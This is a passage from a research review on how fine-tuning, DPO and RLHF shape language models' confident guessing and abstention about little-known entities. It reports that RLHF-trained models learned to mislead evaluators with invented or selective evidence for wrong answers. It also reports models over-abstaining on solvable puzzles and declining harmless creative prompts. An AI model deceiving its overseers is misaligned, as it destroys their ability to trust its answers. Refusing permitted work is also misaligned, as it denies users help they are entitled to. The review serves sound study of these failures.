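| Checkpoint | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
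|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the number of near-certain errors from 63 to 258. DPO added 363 more, the largest increase in absolute terms, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added another 231.

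Near-certain correct answers also became much more common. The near-certain error rate rose 13.7-fold because near-certain answers of all kinds became 4.2 times as common and the share of them that were wrong became 3.3 times as high. Part of the rise in near-certain answers therefore comes from the model becoming surer of things it had right.

But the near-certain answers added at each stage were less reliable than those added at the stage before. About 12% of the net increase was wrong at the supervised stage, 17% at the DPO stage and 24% at the reinforcement stage. A perfectly calibrated model could still be wrong on up to 14% of three-token answers that just pass the threshold, so the final checkpoint's 13% error rate is worrying mainly because most near-certain answers should be well above the threshold.

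The errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views. The tuned Mistral model made near-certain errors on 9.4% of PopQA questions, compared with 4.6% of TriviaQA questions, whose subjects are generally better known. In its near-certain errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth in its predictions. On PopQA it typically ranked 42nd, so the right answer was usually not a close rival to the one the model gave.

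### How far to trust the increase

The size of the increase depends heavily on the prompt format. Huang and colleagues gave base models a plain question after two worked examples, but gave tuned models the question in the chat format their developers recommend. They therefore also tested three tuned models with a plain question. Near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B, still more than the 63, 92 and 18 that the respective base models made.

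They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the excess over the base model for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Even then, the prompts didn't match, because the base model's prompt included two worked examples and the plain question didn't. Tuning clearly has an effect beyond the format, but it is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

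Answer length also distorts the measure. In a second sequence, built on Mistral 7B, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. They fell because the fine-tuned model replied in full sentences, where ordinary words such as "official" had many alternatives and lowered the average probability. With a looser threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy to avoid this problem, but a model that always opens with "The" has low entropy there whether or not it knows the answer. The Tülu 3 answers are only two or three tokens each, so they make a fairer comparison.

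The paper's reported numbers are also inconsistent. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the paper reports 38 near-certain errors in its main comparison and 63 in the sequence above, while its breakdown by question set adds up to 23. In the main comparison, tuning lowers this model's accuracy from 55.3% to 45.6%. In the breakdown, tuning raises it, from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. Near-certain errors increase in every version of the numbers, so the direction is credible, but the exact multiples are not. The paper also leaves unclear whether tuning made these models wrong more often.

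Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of DPO in one experiment by applying it to a tuned Mistral 7B model with 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 near-certain errors before DPO and 1,630 after one pass through the data. The count reached 2,409 after eight passes and was 2,137 after ten, when accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 42.9%. DPO's objective always improves when the model widens the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, even if the gap is already wide. When the researchers capped the gap, ten passes left 1,480 near-certain errors and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. DPO can therefore cause near-certain errors if developers train with it for long enough.

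### The same checkpoints on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* tested the same four Tülu 3 checkpoints and a larger version of the series with 70 billion parameters. Its questions come from 20 datasets, and each is labeled with whether a model should abstain. For example, one question asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and another asks when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, which he did not write.

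The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A second language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The averages below cover all the datasets, and accuracy is measured on the questions that have answers.

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
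|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The researchers report that supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention on most types of question and that reinforcement learning then made it worse. On average, however, supervised fine-tuning did not help the smaller model, because its gains on other questions were cancelled by a sharp drop on those with missing information. The researchers suggest that the training examples included too few questions of this type. DPO brought the clearest gain, about 10 points in each model, while reinforcement learning lowered the average by only 1 or 2 points.

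Their argument against training for reasoning relies more on two other models. DeepSeek R1 Distill scored 0.46, against 0.66 for the Llama model it was built on, and s1.1 scored 0.43, against 0.71 for the Qwen model it came from. Both were more accurate than the originals. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so its lower score doesn't measure the effect of applying reinforcement learning directly.

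Huang and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the errors that the smaller Tülu 3 model made with near certainty, while *AbstentionBench* found that the same step improved the model's abstention by 10 points. These results are compatible, because DPO could teach a model to point out that a question rests on a mistake and also make it more confident in whatever name it gives when a prompt demands one.

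Neither result shows how often the checkpoints say "I don't know" about a minor author. Every question in Huang and colleagues' test has an answer, and the prompt discourages abstention. *AbstentionBench* lets models abstain, but most of its unanswerable questions are ones that nobody could answer as asked. Spotting a missing detail or a false premise takes a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. The judge also counted replies such as requests for clarification and answers with caveats as abstentions, so a model could score better by hedging more without becoming more willing to admit ignorance.

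### When "Unknown" is on the menu

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model abstains on questions it could have answered. They gave models logic puzzles whose premises make a conclusion either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option.

Three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of these solvable puzzles, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. The researchers call this abstention inflation. It hardly occurred on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options.

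Without the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered 66% of the puzzles they had abstained on. Guessing between true and false would give 50%, so they could solve about a third of these puzzles. Much of the abstention was therefore reasonable, and by a strict definition only that third was over-abstention. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often (85% of the time) on puzzles where it was the right answer. But offering "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to having a spare option.

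To find out why models choose "Unknown" on solvable puzzles, Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of these abstentions. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two larger sizes, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy but made little difference to abstention. The claim that instruction tuning inflates abstention therefore holds for the small Gemma models but may not extend to larger ones.

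The researchers suggest that developers' training examples contain abstentions because some problems have no solution and others are too hard for the model. The final reply looks the same in both cases, so a model may learn to pick "Unknown" whenever the reasoning gets difficult. The Gemma comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because the researchers did not vary the training examples.

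### Why the results differ

The studies gave models very different opportunities to abstain, and they counted different things.

| Study | Questions | How the prompt treats abstention | What the researchers counted | Obscure entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivgi and colleagues | Lists of facts | Asks for 25 items | Repeated and false items | Only in a comparison of model sizes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sums, anagrams, cities, science, reformatting | Leaves the reply open | Replies that answer wrongly or not at all | Less popular cities, as one task |
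| Huang and colleagues | PopQA and TriviaQA | Asks for a name only | Wrong answers with high token probabilities | Mixed with popular ones, ranked by page views |
| *AbstentionBench* | Mostly unanswerable questions | Leaves the reply open | Abstentions, as judged by a model | No separate set |
| Ling and colleagues | True-or-false logic puzzles | Lists "Unknown" as an option | Choices of "Unknown" | None |

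In these studies, tuning tends to increase guessing when the prompt pushes for an answer, but it increased abstention with the one prompt that offers "Unknown". We should expect this pattern if tuning makes a model more responsive to the prompt, which is plausible because tuned models follow instructions better. None of the studies tested this directly by putting the same obscure questions to the same checkpoints under all three kinds of prompt.

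Only two of the studies show how the results of base and tuned models vary with popularity. Huang and colleagues did so for the subjects in PopQA but didn't measure abstention. Zhou and colleagues did so for cities but counted avoidance, which is broader than abstention. The other three don't show whether tuning affects responses about obscure entities differently from responses about famous ones.

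Comparing checkpoints also doesn't isolate the training method, because the training data changes at the same time. In the Tülu 3 series, supervised fine-tuning used about 940,000 varied examples, DPO used pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. A fall in abstention at the last stage could come from the reward, the subject matter or both. DPO may also affect a fine-tuned model differently from a base model.

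Different post-training methods can produce different results from the same base model. In *AbstentionBench*, Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 for abstention recall, while the final Tülu 3 version scored 0.51. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) notes that Meta explicitly trained its model to decline questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. This may explain the gap, but something else must also matter, since the 70-billion-parameter versions scored about the same (0.64 for Meta's and 0.66 for Tülu 3).

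Differences in how researchers run the models also make comparison harder. Huang and colleagues always took the most probable next token, while *AbstentionBench* sampled replies with some randomness, which can turn an uncertain model's answer into an abstention or the reverse. A base model's failure to abstain is hard to interpret. The model may be unable to detect that it doesn't know the answer, or it may just be continuing the text in the most likely way.

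### A signal that the base model already has

Examining the models' internal activity can help separate these two possibilities. Ferrando and colleagues asked whether a base model distinguishes entities it can recall facts about from those it can't, and whether its tuned version uses that distinction when deciding to abstain.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 base models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. This makes the unknown group a better match for obscure entities than the unanswerable questions above, although a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group.

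They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known and unknown entities. Some were active almost exclusively on one group. To find the most general features, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types of entity. The best feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and the best one for known entities responded to Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine". Features like these were clearest in the middle layers.

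Ferrando and colleagues tested these features, which came from the base model, in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities, and it abstained on some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model abstained almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made abstention slightly less common, and in one case the model invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. They used ten random features as a control.

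The researchers strengthened the feature by adding a signal about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity, which could trigger behaviour that the feature doesn't usually control. A second experiment is more convincing. When they altered the chat model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity feature, abstentions fell sharply. The chat model therefore seems to depend on this feature when it abstains without intervention.

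The researchers conclude that tuning repurposed a mechanism that already existed in the base model. This is reasonable, since the autoencoders had learned their features from the base model. The evidence is strongest for Gemma 2 2B, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature may also track how easily the model can recall facts rather than whether it has stored them. This distinction matters because Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to produce many facts they have stored. A model that abstains because of such a feature might have found the answer with more time to reason.

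Huang and colleagues' data also suggest that tuning leaves internal knowledge signals largely intact. They trained simple classifiers on activity in Mistral 7B's middle layers to tell which near-certain answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the classifier at layer 24 scored the right one higher 78% of the time in the base model and 79% after ten passes of DPO. They write elsewhere that near-certain errors give no early warning inside the network, but this result suggests otherwise.

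By contrast, signals in the tuned models' output were much weaker. Checking whether ten sampled answers agree, a common way to detect guesses, was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong near-certain answers, because the tuned Mistral model repeated the same wrong name in about 68% of cases.

Ling and colleagues found a related pattern in three versions of Olmo 3 7B. They measured how much the probability of "Unknown" rose when the prompt listed it as an option. Some rise is inevitable because the prompt then contains the word. On a logarithmic scale, the rise was 5.4 in the base model and 11.7 after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The rise appeared only in the last 8 of the 33 layers. Supervised fine-tuning therefore strengthened the base model's existing response, while reinforcement learning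 on its own almost removed it. The puzzles involve no obscure entities, so this doesn't show that the same training would connect the unknown-entity feature to abstention.

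## Controlled experiments: what teaches a model to guess

Controlled experiments, unlike comparisons of published checkpoints, change one part of post-training and keep the rest as fixed as possible. Researchers have used them to test two suspected causes of guessing: supervised fine-tuning on facts the base model never learned, and preference tuning in which people, or models trained to imitate their judgments, favour a fluent wrong answer over "I don't know".

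Most of this evidence applies to obscure entities only by extrapolation. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, counted abstentions on questions about real people and things, many little known. Two other teams trained models on real facts from Wikidata, some very obscure, but mainly measured accuracy. Only one of them also counted abstentions, in a small additional experiment. The rest used trivia, exam questions, invented facts or long passages of text.

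### Why an unknowable answer teaches guessing

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an example in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. Suppose the fine-tuning data pairs the question "When was John Estes born?" with the answer "1987", and the base model learned nothing about Estes in pretraining. The model can't infer the year from his name, but training still rewards it for making that answer more likely. It can do so by learning to give a plausible year whenever it is asked when someone it doesn't know was born.

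Some arithmetic shows how this discourages abstention. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the target answer. Suppose the model initially puts 30% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 70% over plausible years. If it moves the 30% onto the years in proportion, its loss falls by −log 0.7, or about 0.36, although it has learned nothing about Estes. Memorising the date would lower the loss further but only on that one question, whereas moving probability away from "I don't know" lowers it on every example of this kind, so all of them train the model to abstain less.

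Questions that the model can answer also have training targets other than "I don't know", but they are less of a problem because a base model already has some internal signal of whether it recognises an entity. If every training question were familiar, the model could learn to answer familiar questions without learning anything about how to respond to unfamiliar ones. Training it on correct answers to unfamiliar questions teaches it to answer those too.

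### Models copy the answers attached to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear demonstration that finetuning data shapes how a model guesses. They proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" for questions it can't answer. This guess is the single distribution of responses that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples. Because it ignores the question, it depends only on the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in the training data.

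"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" reports an experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For unfamiliar questions, the first model's training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the second model's were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters and the second model's approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

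They then trained three models on TriviaQA and measured how unfamiliar each question was by how many of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The first model was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of abstentions in the training data therefore matters less than which questions they are paired with.

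Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, which was the better strategy because a guess had some chance of scoring 2. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained.

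The three TriviaQA models differ only in their training targets, so the experiment is strong evidence that the targets for unfamiliar questions control how a model responds to other unfamiliar questions of the same type. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiment does not show how far a habit learned on trivia would spread across the mix of essays, code, advice and facts in a developer's fine-tuning data. TriviaQA is also a general quiz set, so its unfamiliar questions are not necessarily about obscure entities.

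### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. They used EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and the mid-sized base version of Google's PaLM 2. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten sets of worked examples, and counted a question as unknown if every answer was wrong. This was true of 36% of the questions. One unknown question was where Benedict is. The reference answer is Hubbard County, and the model's answers included Louisiana and Washington.

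They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, all paired with correct answers, and then measured accuracy on new questions. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown questions rose. The size of the harm depended on how long training lasted, because the model memorised the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to produce the known ones. When the researchers stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, at the point of best accuracy, the model had memorised few unknown facts, and removing those examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown examples did clear harm. A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

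accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

The model also got worse at seven types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, training it on the location of an unknown place could make it worse at naming the founder of something else. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering questions without knowing the answers.

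In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and reached a different explanation. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on facts the model had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. They then taught the model invented facts about which countries locations are in, giving some locations names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee".

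Fine-tuning on a million new facts cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points when the new facts used name-like locations, but by at most 4 when they used random identifiers. The model memorised the new facts completely in both cases. If fine-tuning on unknown facts taught a general habit of baseless answering, the damage should have been similar. With 10,000 facts, damage rose steadily as the invented names became more similar to real cities in the model's internal representations, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for the most name-like. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts mostly overwrite old ones about similar-sounding entities.

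This is a good explanation of why models forget, but it doesn't settle why they guess. The accuracy test included only questions the model had known the answers to, so it would not detect a model that kept all of those facts but lost its ability to abstain on unfamiliar names. The experiment therefore undermines Gekhman and colleagues' reading of their own accuracy results, but not the separate claim that training a model on answers it cannot know teaches it to answer when it should abstain.

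Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account of forgetting predicts that a model forgets a fact more easily when it favours the right answer over the alternatives by a smaller margin. This margin is probably small for many facts about little-known people, so those facts should be among the first forgotten. The experiment did not test this prediction on obscure entities, since it used only facts that the model always got right.

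Gekhman and colleagues ran one smaller experiment on abstention. They took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". When trained on the real answers, the model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. When trained on the replacements, it attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all questions right and 22.4% wrong. The unknown questions were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the responses paired with them.

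### Learning new facts can erase abstention

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model lose its ability to abstain. They used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which could both already abstain on questions about unknown facts. They fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of new facts. Two sets were invented, and the third came from news events in the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. They then asked unrelated questions that the models had no way to answer, and human judges counted the replies in which the model expressed a lack of knowledge.

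After fine-tuning of all their weights, both models had learned the new facts perfectly, and their abstention score was zero on all three sets. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, left scores between 0 and 0.15. For example, when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model replied that it had no information. After LoRA training on unrelated invented facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

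The result is striking, but the training was extreme. The researchers trained the models until they could reproduce the new facts almost word for word, and Gekhman and colleagues found that most harm appears late in such training. The main comparison also lacks a run on facts the models already knew, in the same question-and-answer format, so it can't separate the effect of new facts from the effect of training on thousands of short factual answers with no abstentions. Since the test questions were unverifiable or fictitious, the experiment shows that the models abstained less where every model should abstain, and only suggests what would happen with questions about a real but minor author.

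SEAT, the researchers' remedy, freezes most of the weights and copies each training example, replacing the name with an invented one. It then penalises the model for responding to the copies differently from how it did before fine-tuning. With both measures, abstention scores were at least 0.95 in every case and the models still learned nearly all the new facts, so learning new facts doesn't have to destroy abstention. The damage seems to occur when training on one name also changes how the model responds to other, unfamiliar names.

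### Training answers matched to what the model knows

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of unknown facts in ordinary instruction data, where a single answer can contain a dozen claims. They started with Qwen 3 4B as the base model and 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers.

Their method breaks each written answer into separate claims. For each claim that requires knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this test, the base model knew 79% of the claims. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains.

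The most informative experiment varied only the share of known claims in the answers, keeping the same prompts and the same numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and abstentions (302). The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and descriptions of 500 other real entities from the WildHalu set, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The count of unsupported claims below is calculated from their figures.

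| Known claims in the training answers | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Unsupported claims in biographies | Abstentions on 500 WildHalu entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 97 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 45 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 22 |

All three models were trained on the same 302 examples of abstention, but only the model whose other training answers contained no unknown claims abstained often on biographies. Kang and colleagues' account explains this well. When ordinary answers contain only known claims, the data pairs unfamiliar subjects only with abstention. If half the claims in those answers are unknown, the data also pairs unfamiliar subjects with confident detail, and the model learns to supply detail.

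This is the best evidence that unknown facts in training answers cause models to guess about real, little-known people. The biographies are the harder test, since after ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers, 36% of the model's claims in biographies were supported, compared with 77% of its claims about WildHalu entities. Lacking a Wikipedia page therefore did not make an entity obscure to the model.

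The experiment has some limitations. No condition had a share of known content between 50% and 100%, although the original answers were about 79% known, so the results don't show how much unknown content a developer can tolerate. Answers were also longer in the fully known condition, averaging 16.5 claims versus 12.6 in the fully unknown one. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset.

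Matching the training facts to what the model knows was also not enough by itself to teach abstention. An earlier method, UNIT-cut, deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The model trained this way wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary one (45% of its claims were supported, compared with 36%), but it abstained on only 3 of the 500 people. To learn to abstain, a model seems to need training data with examples of abstaining and no examples that contradict them.

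The model trained with the full rewriting method abstained on 252 biographies and gave about half as many supported claims as the ordinary model (2,561 against 5,061). Most of its abstentions on people and other entities were on subjects about which the ordinary model invented facts. However, it also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly creative writing requests that required no obscure knowledge.

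### What the DPO loss does to "I don't know"

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the DPO loss. For a prompt with a preferred response A and a rejected response B, it is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to response A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss compares how much the probabilities of A and B have changed from the starting model, and it falls as the change increasingly favours A. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

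At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose A then becomes twice as likely and B half as likely. With β = 1 the loss drops to 0.22, so training on this pair is mostly done. With β = 0.1 it drops only to 0.63, so widening the gap can still lower the loss a lot.

Preference training affects abstention differently depending on whether "I don't know" is the rejected response or is absent from the pair. If both responses are answers, such as "He was born in 1987" and "He was born in 1990", the loss may not affect abstention at all. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the shared opening cancels out and the loss depends only on the tokens where the replies differ. The model decides whether to answer or abstain in its first few tokens, so the pair exerts no direct pressure on that choice. Supervised fine-tuning on either reply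 would have raised the probability of the opening as well as the year.

When "I don't know" is the rejected response in a preference pair, each update lowers its probability and raises that of the preferred answer. The effect is strongest on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round, and it weakens as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly. If abstentions appear in the data only as rejected responses, no pair raises their probability, and nothing in the loss trains the model to treat questions about a minor footballer differently from questions about a famous one.

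Real raters disagree with one another, so it is useful to know where training would end up if the model saw a large number of judgments. Rafailov and colleagues assume, as most work on preferences does, that each response has a hidden quality score and that the odds of raters choosing one response over another depend on the difference between the scores. Combined with their formula for the best model under this objective, that gives a simple rule:

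new odds of abstaining = old odds × (odds that raters choose the abstention)^(1/β)

The odds here compare "I don't know" with one wrong answer. The table shows how often the model would choose "I don't know" over that answer if it started out choosing each half the time.

| Raters who choose "I don't know" over the wrong answer | Model abstains, β = 1 | Model abstains, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
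| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% |

When β is small, the model almost always gives the response that raters prefer, even if only a slight majority prefer it. RLHF with a learned reward and the same constraint has the same best solution, so the same rule applies. These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real training usually stops earlier or goes wrong in other ways. But they show why it matters which response raters prefer, even when the preference is weak.

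Whether ratings teach a model to guess or abstain depends on whether raters can tell that an answer is wrong. A rater who looks up a footballer's birthday would probably choose "I don't know" over a wrong date, but one who can't find the birthday may choose the date because it seems more helpful.

### What raters and reward models prefer

The measurements behind the claim that raters dislike abstentions mostly concern answers that express doubt rather than refusals to answer. Researchers still often state the claim as fact. *The Polite Liar* (2025), for example, asserts that raters penalise responses that refuse to answer or admit uncertainty.

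In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched public preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty. These appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, people chose texts with such expressions about 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers also tested a reward model (the component that scores responses during RLHF) trained on these datasets, using answers to questions about capital cities that opened in different ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that opened by stressing certainty scored 0.82, and answers that opened with phrases like "I think it's" scored −1.86.

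People preferred the plain statement only slightly, but the reward model appears to prefer it strongly. On the scale that preference models normally use, a gap of 5.9 points would mean that the model chooses the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the replies in the reward-model test were unusually short and formulaic, but it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learned from.

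Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the same bias had lasted through two more years of work on reward models. They tested five newer models, including the leader on a standard ranking at the time, on commonsense, mathematics and general knowledge questions. All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When only the correct answer had this opening, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues did not train language models against these reward models, so their results don't show how the bias would affect a language model's behaviour.

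*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) linked reward models' preference for confident responses to overconfidence in the language models trained with them, using numerical scores instead of wording. The researchers added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to responses in a standard test set. When the responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the version with high confidence, even for responses that people had rejected. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train language models with either an ordinary reward model or one corrected to favour low confidence on rejected responses. The ordinary reward model generally made the language models' stated confidence less accurate than it had been before RLHF. The corrected one made it more accurate, with similar or better performance on the questions.

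A control run used the same prompts with the ordinary reward model and did worse than the run with the corrected one, so the improvement came at least partly from the reward. This is the clearest evidence that biased reward scores affect a model's behaviour. However, every model in the experiment had to answer before stating its confidence, and the questions covered only commonsense and school mathematics. Applying the result to abstention on questions about obscure people is therefore an extrapolation.

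A reward model that takes points off an answer for sounding unsure might well take more off a reply with no answer, though this is an extrapolation. Developers can write rating instructions that reverse this. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an honesty rubric that gives 1 point out of 5 to a reply that is confident and entirely wrong, and 3 points to "I don't know". A dataset built from these ratings would rank the abstention above a confident error, provided the rater recognised the error.

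### When raters cannot spot the error

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudge a model's answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choices. They then applied RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage.

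RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 9 points but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after with the first reward model, and 46.7% before and 70.2% after with the second. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment on programming problems, RLHF also raised approval without improving the programs.

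The passages were available and the questions were about their contents, so the results do not measure knowledge of obscure entities. The model also could not abstain. But the figures show how much a persuadable rater changes the incentives in the theory of grading. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of guessing a minor author's birthplace, and that raters approve every right answer and 70.2% of wrong ones. They would approve about 73% of its guesses, while an automatic check would approve 10%. Abstaining would do as well with raters only if they approved about 73% of abstentions. Raters judging claims about an obscure person may do worse than these evaluators, since they often have no passage to consult, though they may also be more suspicious.

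Reward models have a related weakness because they are language models with gaps in their own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers to TriviaQA and MMLU questions were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model learned to give high scores to any answer on an unfamiliar subject. When all of them were wrong answers, it learned to give low scores. A reward model that has no information about a minor author can't check a guess about the author's birthplace, so its score depends on how the unfamiliar examples in its training data were labeled. Kang and colleagues found that scores that are too high harm later training more than scores that are too low.

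None of these studies trained a model on raters' choices between "I don't know" and a wrong answer about an obscure entity. One set of checkpoints suggests that preference tuning doesn't always favour guessing. Becker and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B abstained on 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning and on 200 after DPO, although comparing checkpoints can't show which preference pairs caused the change.

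## Trials of refusal-aware tuning

If a model copies whatever responses its training data pairs with unfamiliar questions, a developer can teach it to abstain by pairing those questions with "I don't know". In refusal-aware tuning, the developer finds out which training questions the model can't answer and makes an abstention the target reply for those questions only. The main trials date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly used Meta's Llama 2 or older models, so their percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The trials still matter because later work uses the same method and has not settled the dispute they began about how far the learned abstention generalizes.

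### From a question to a training example

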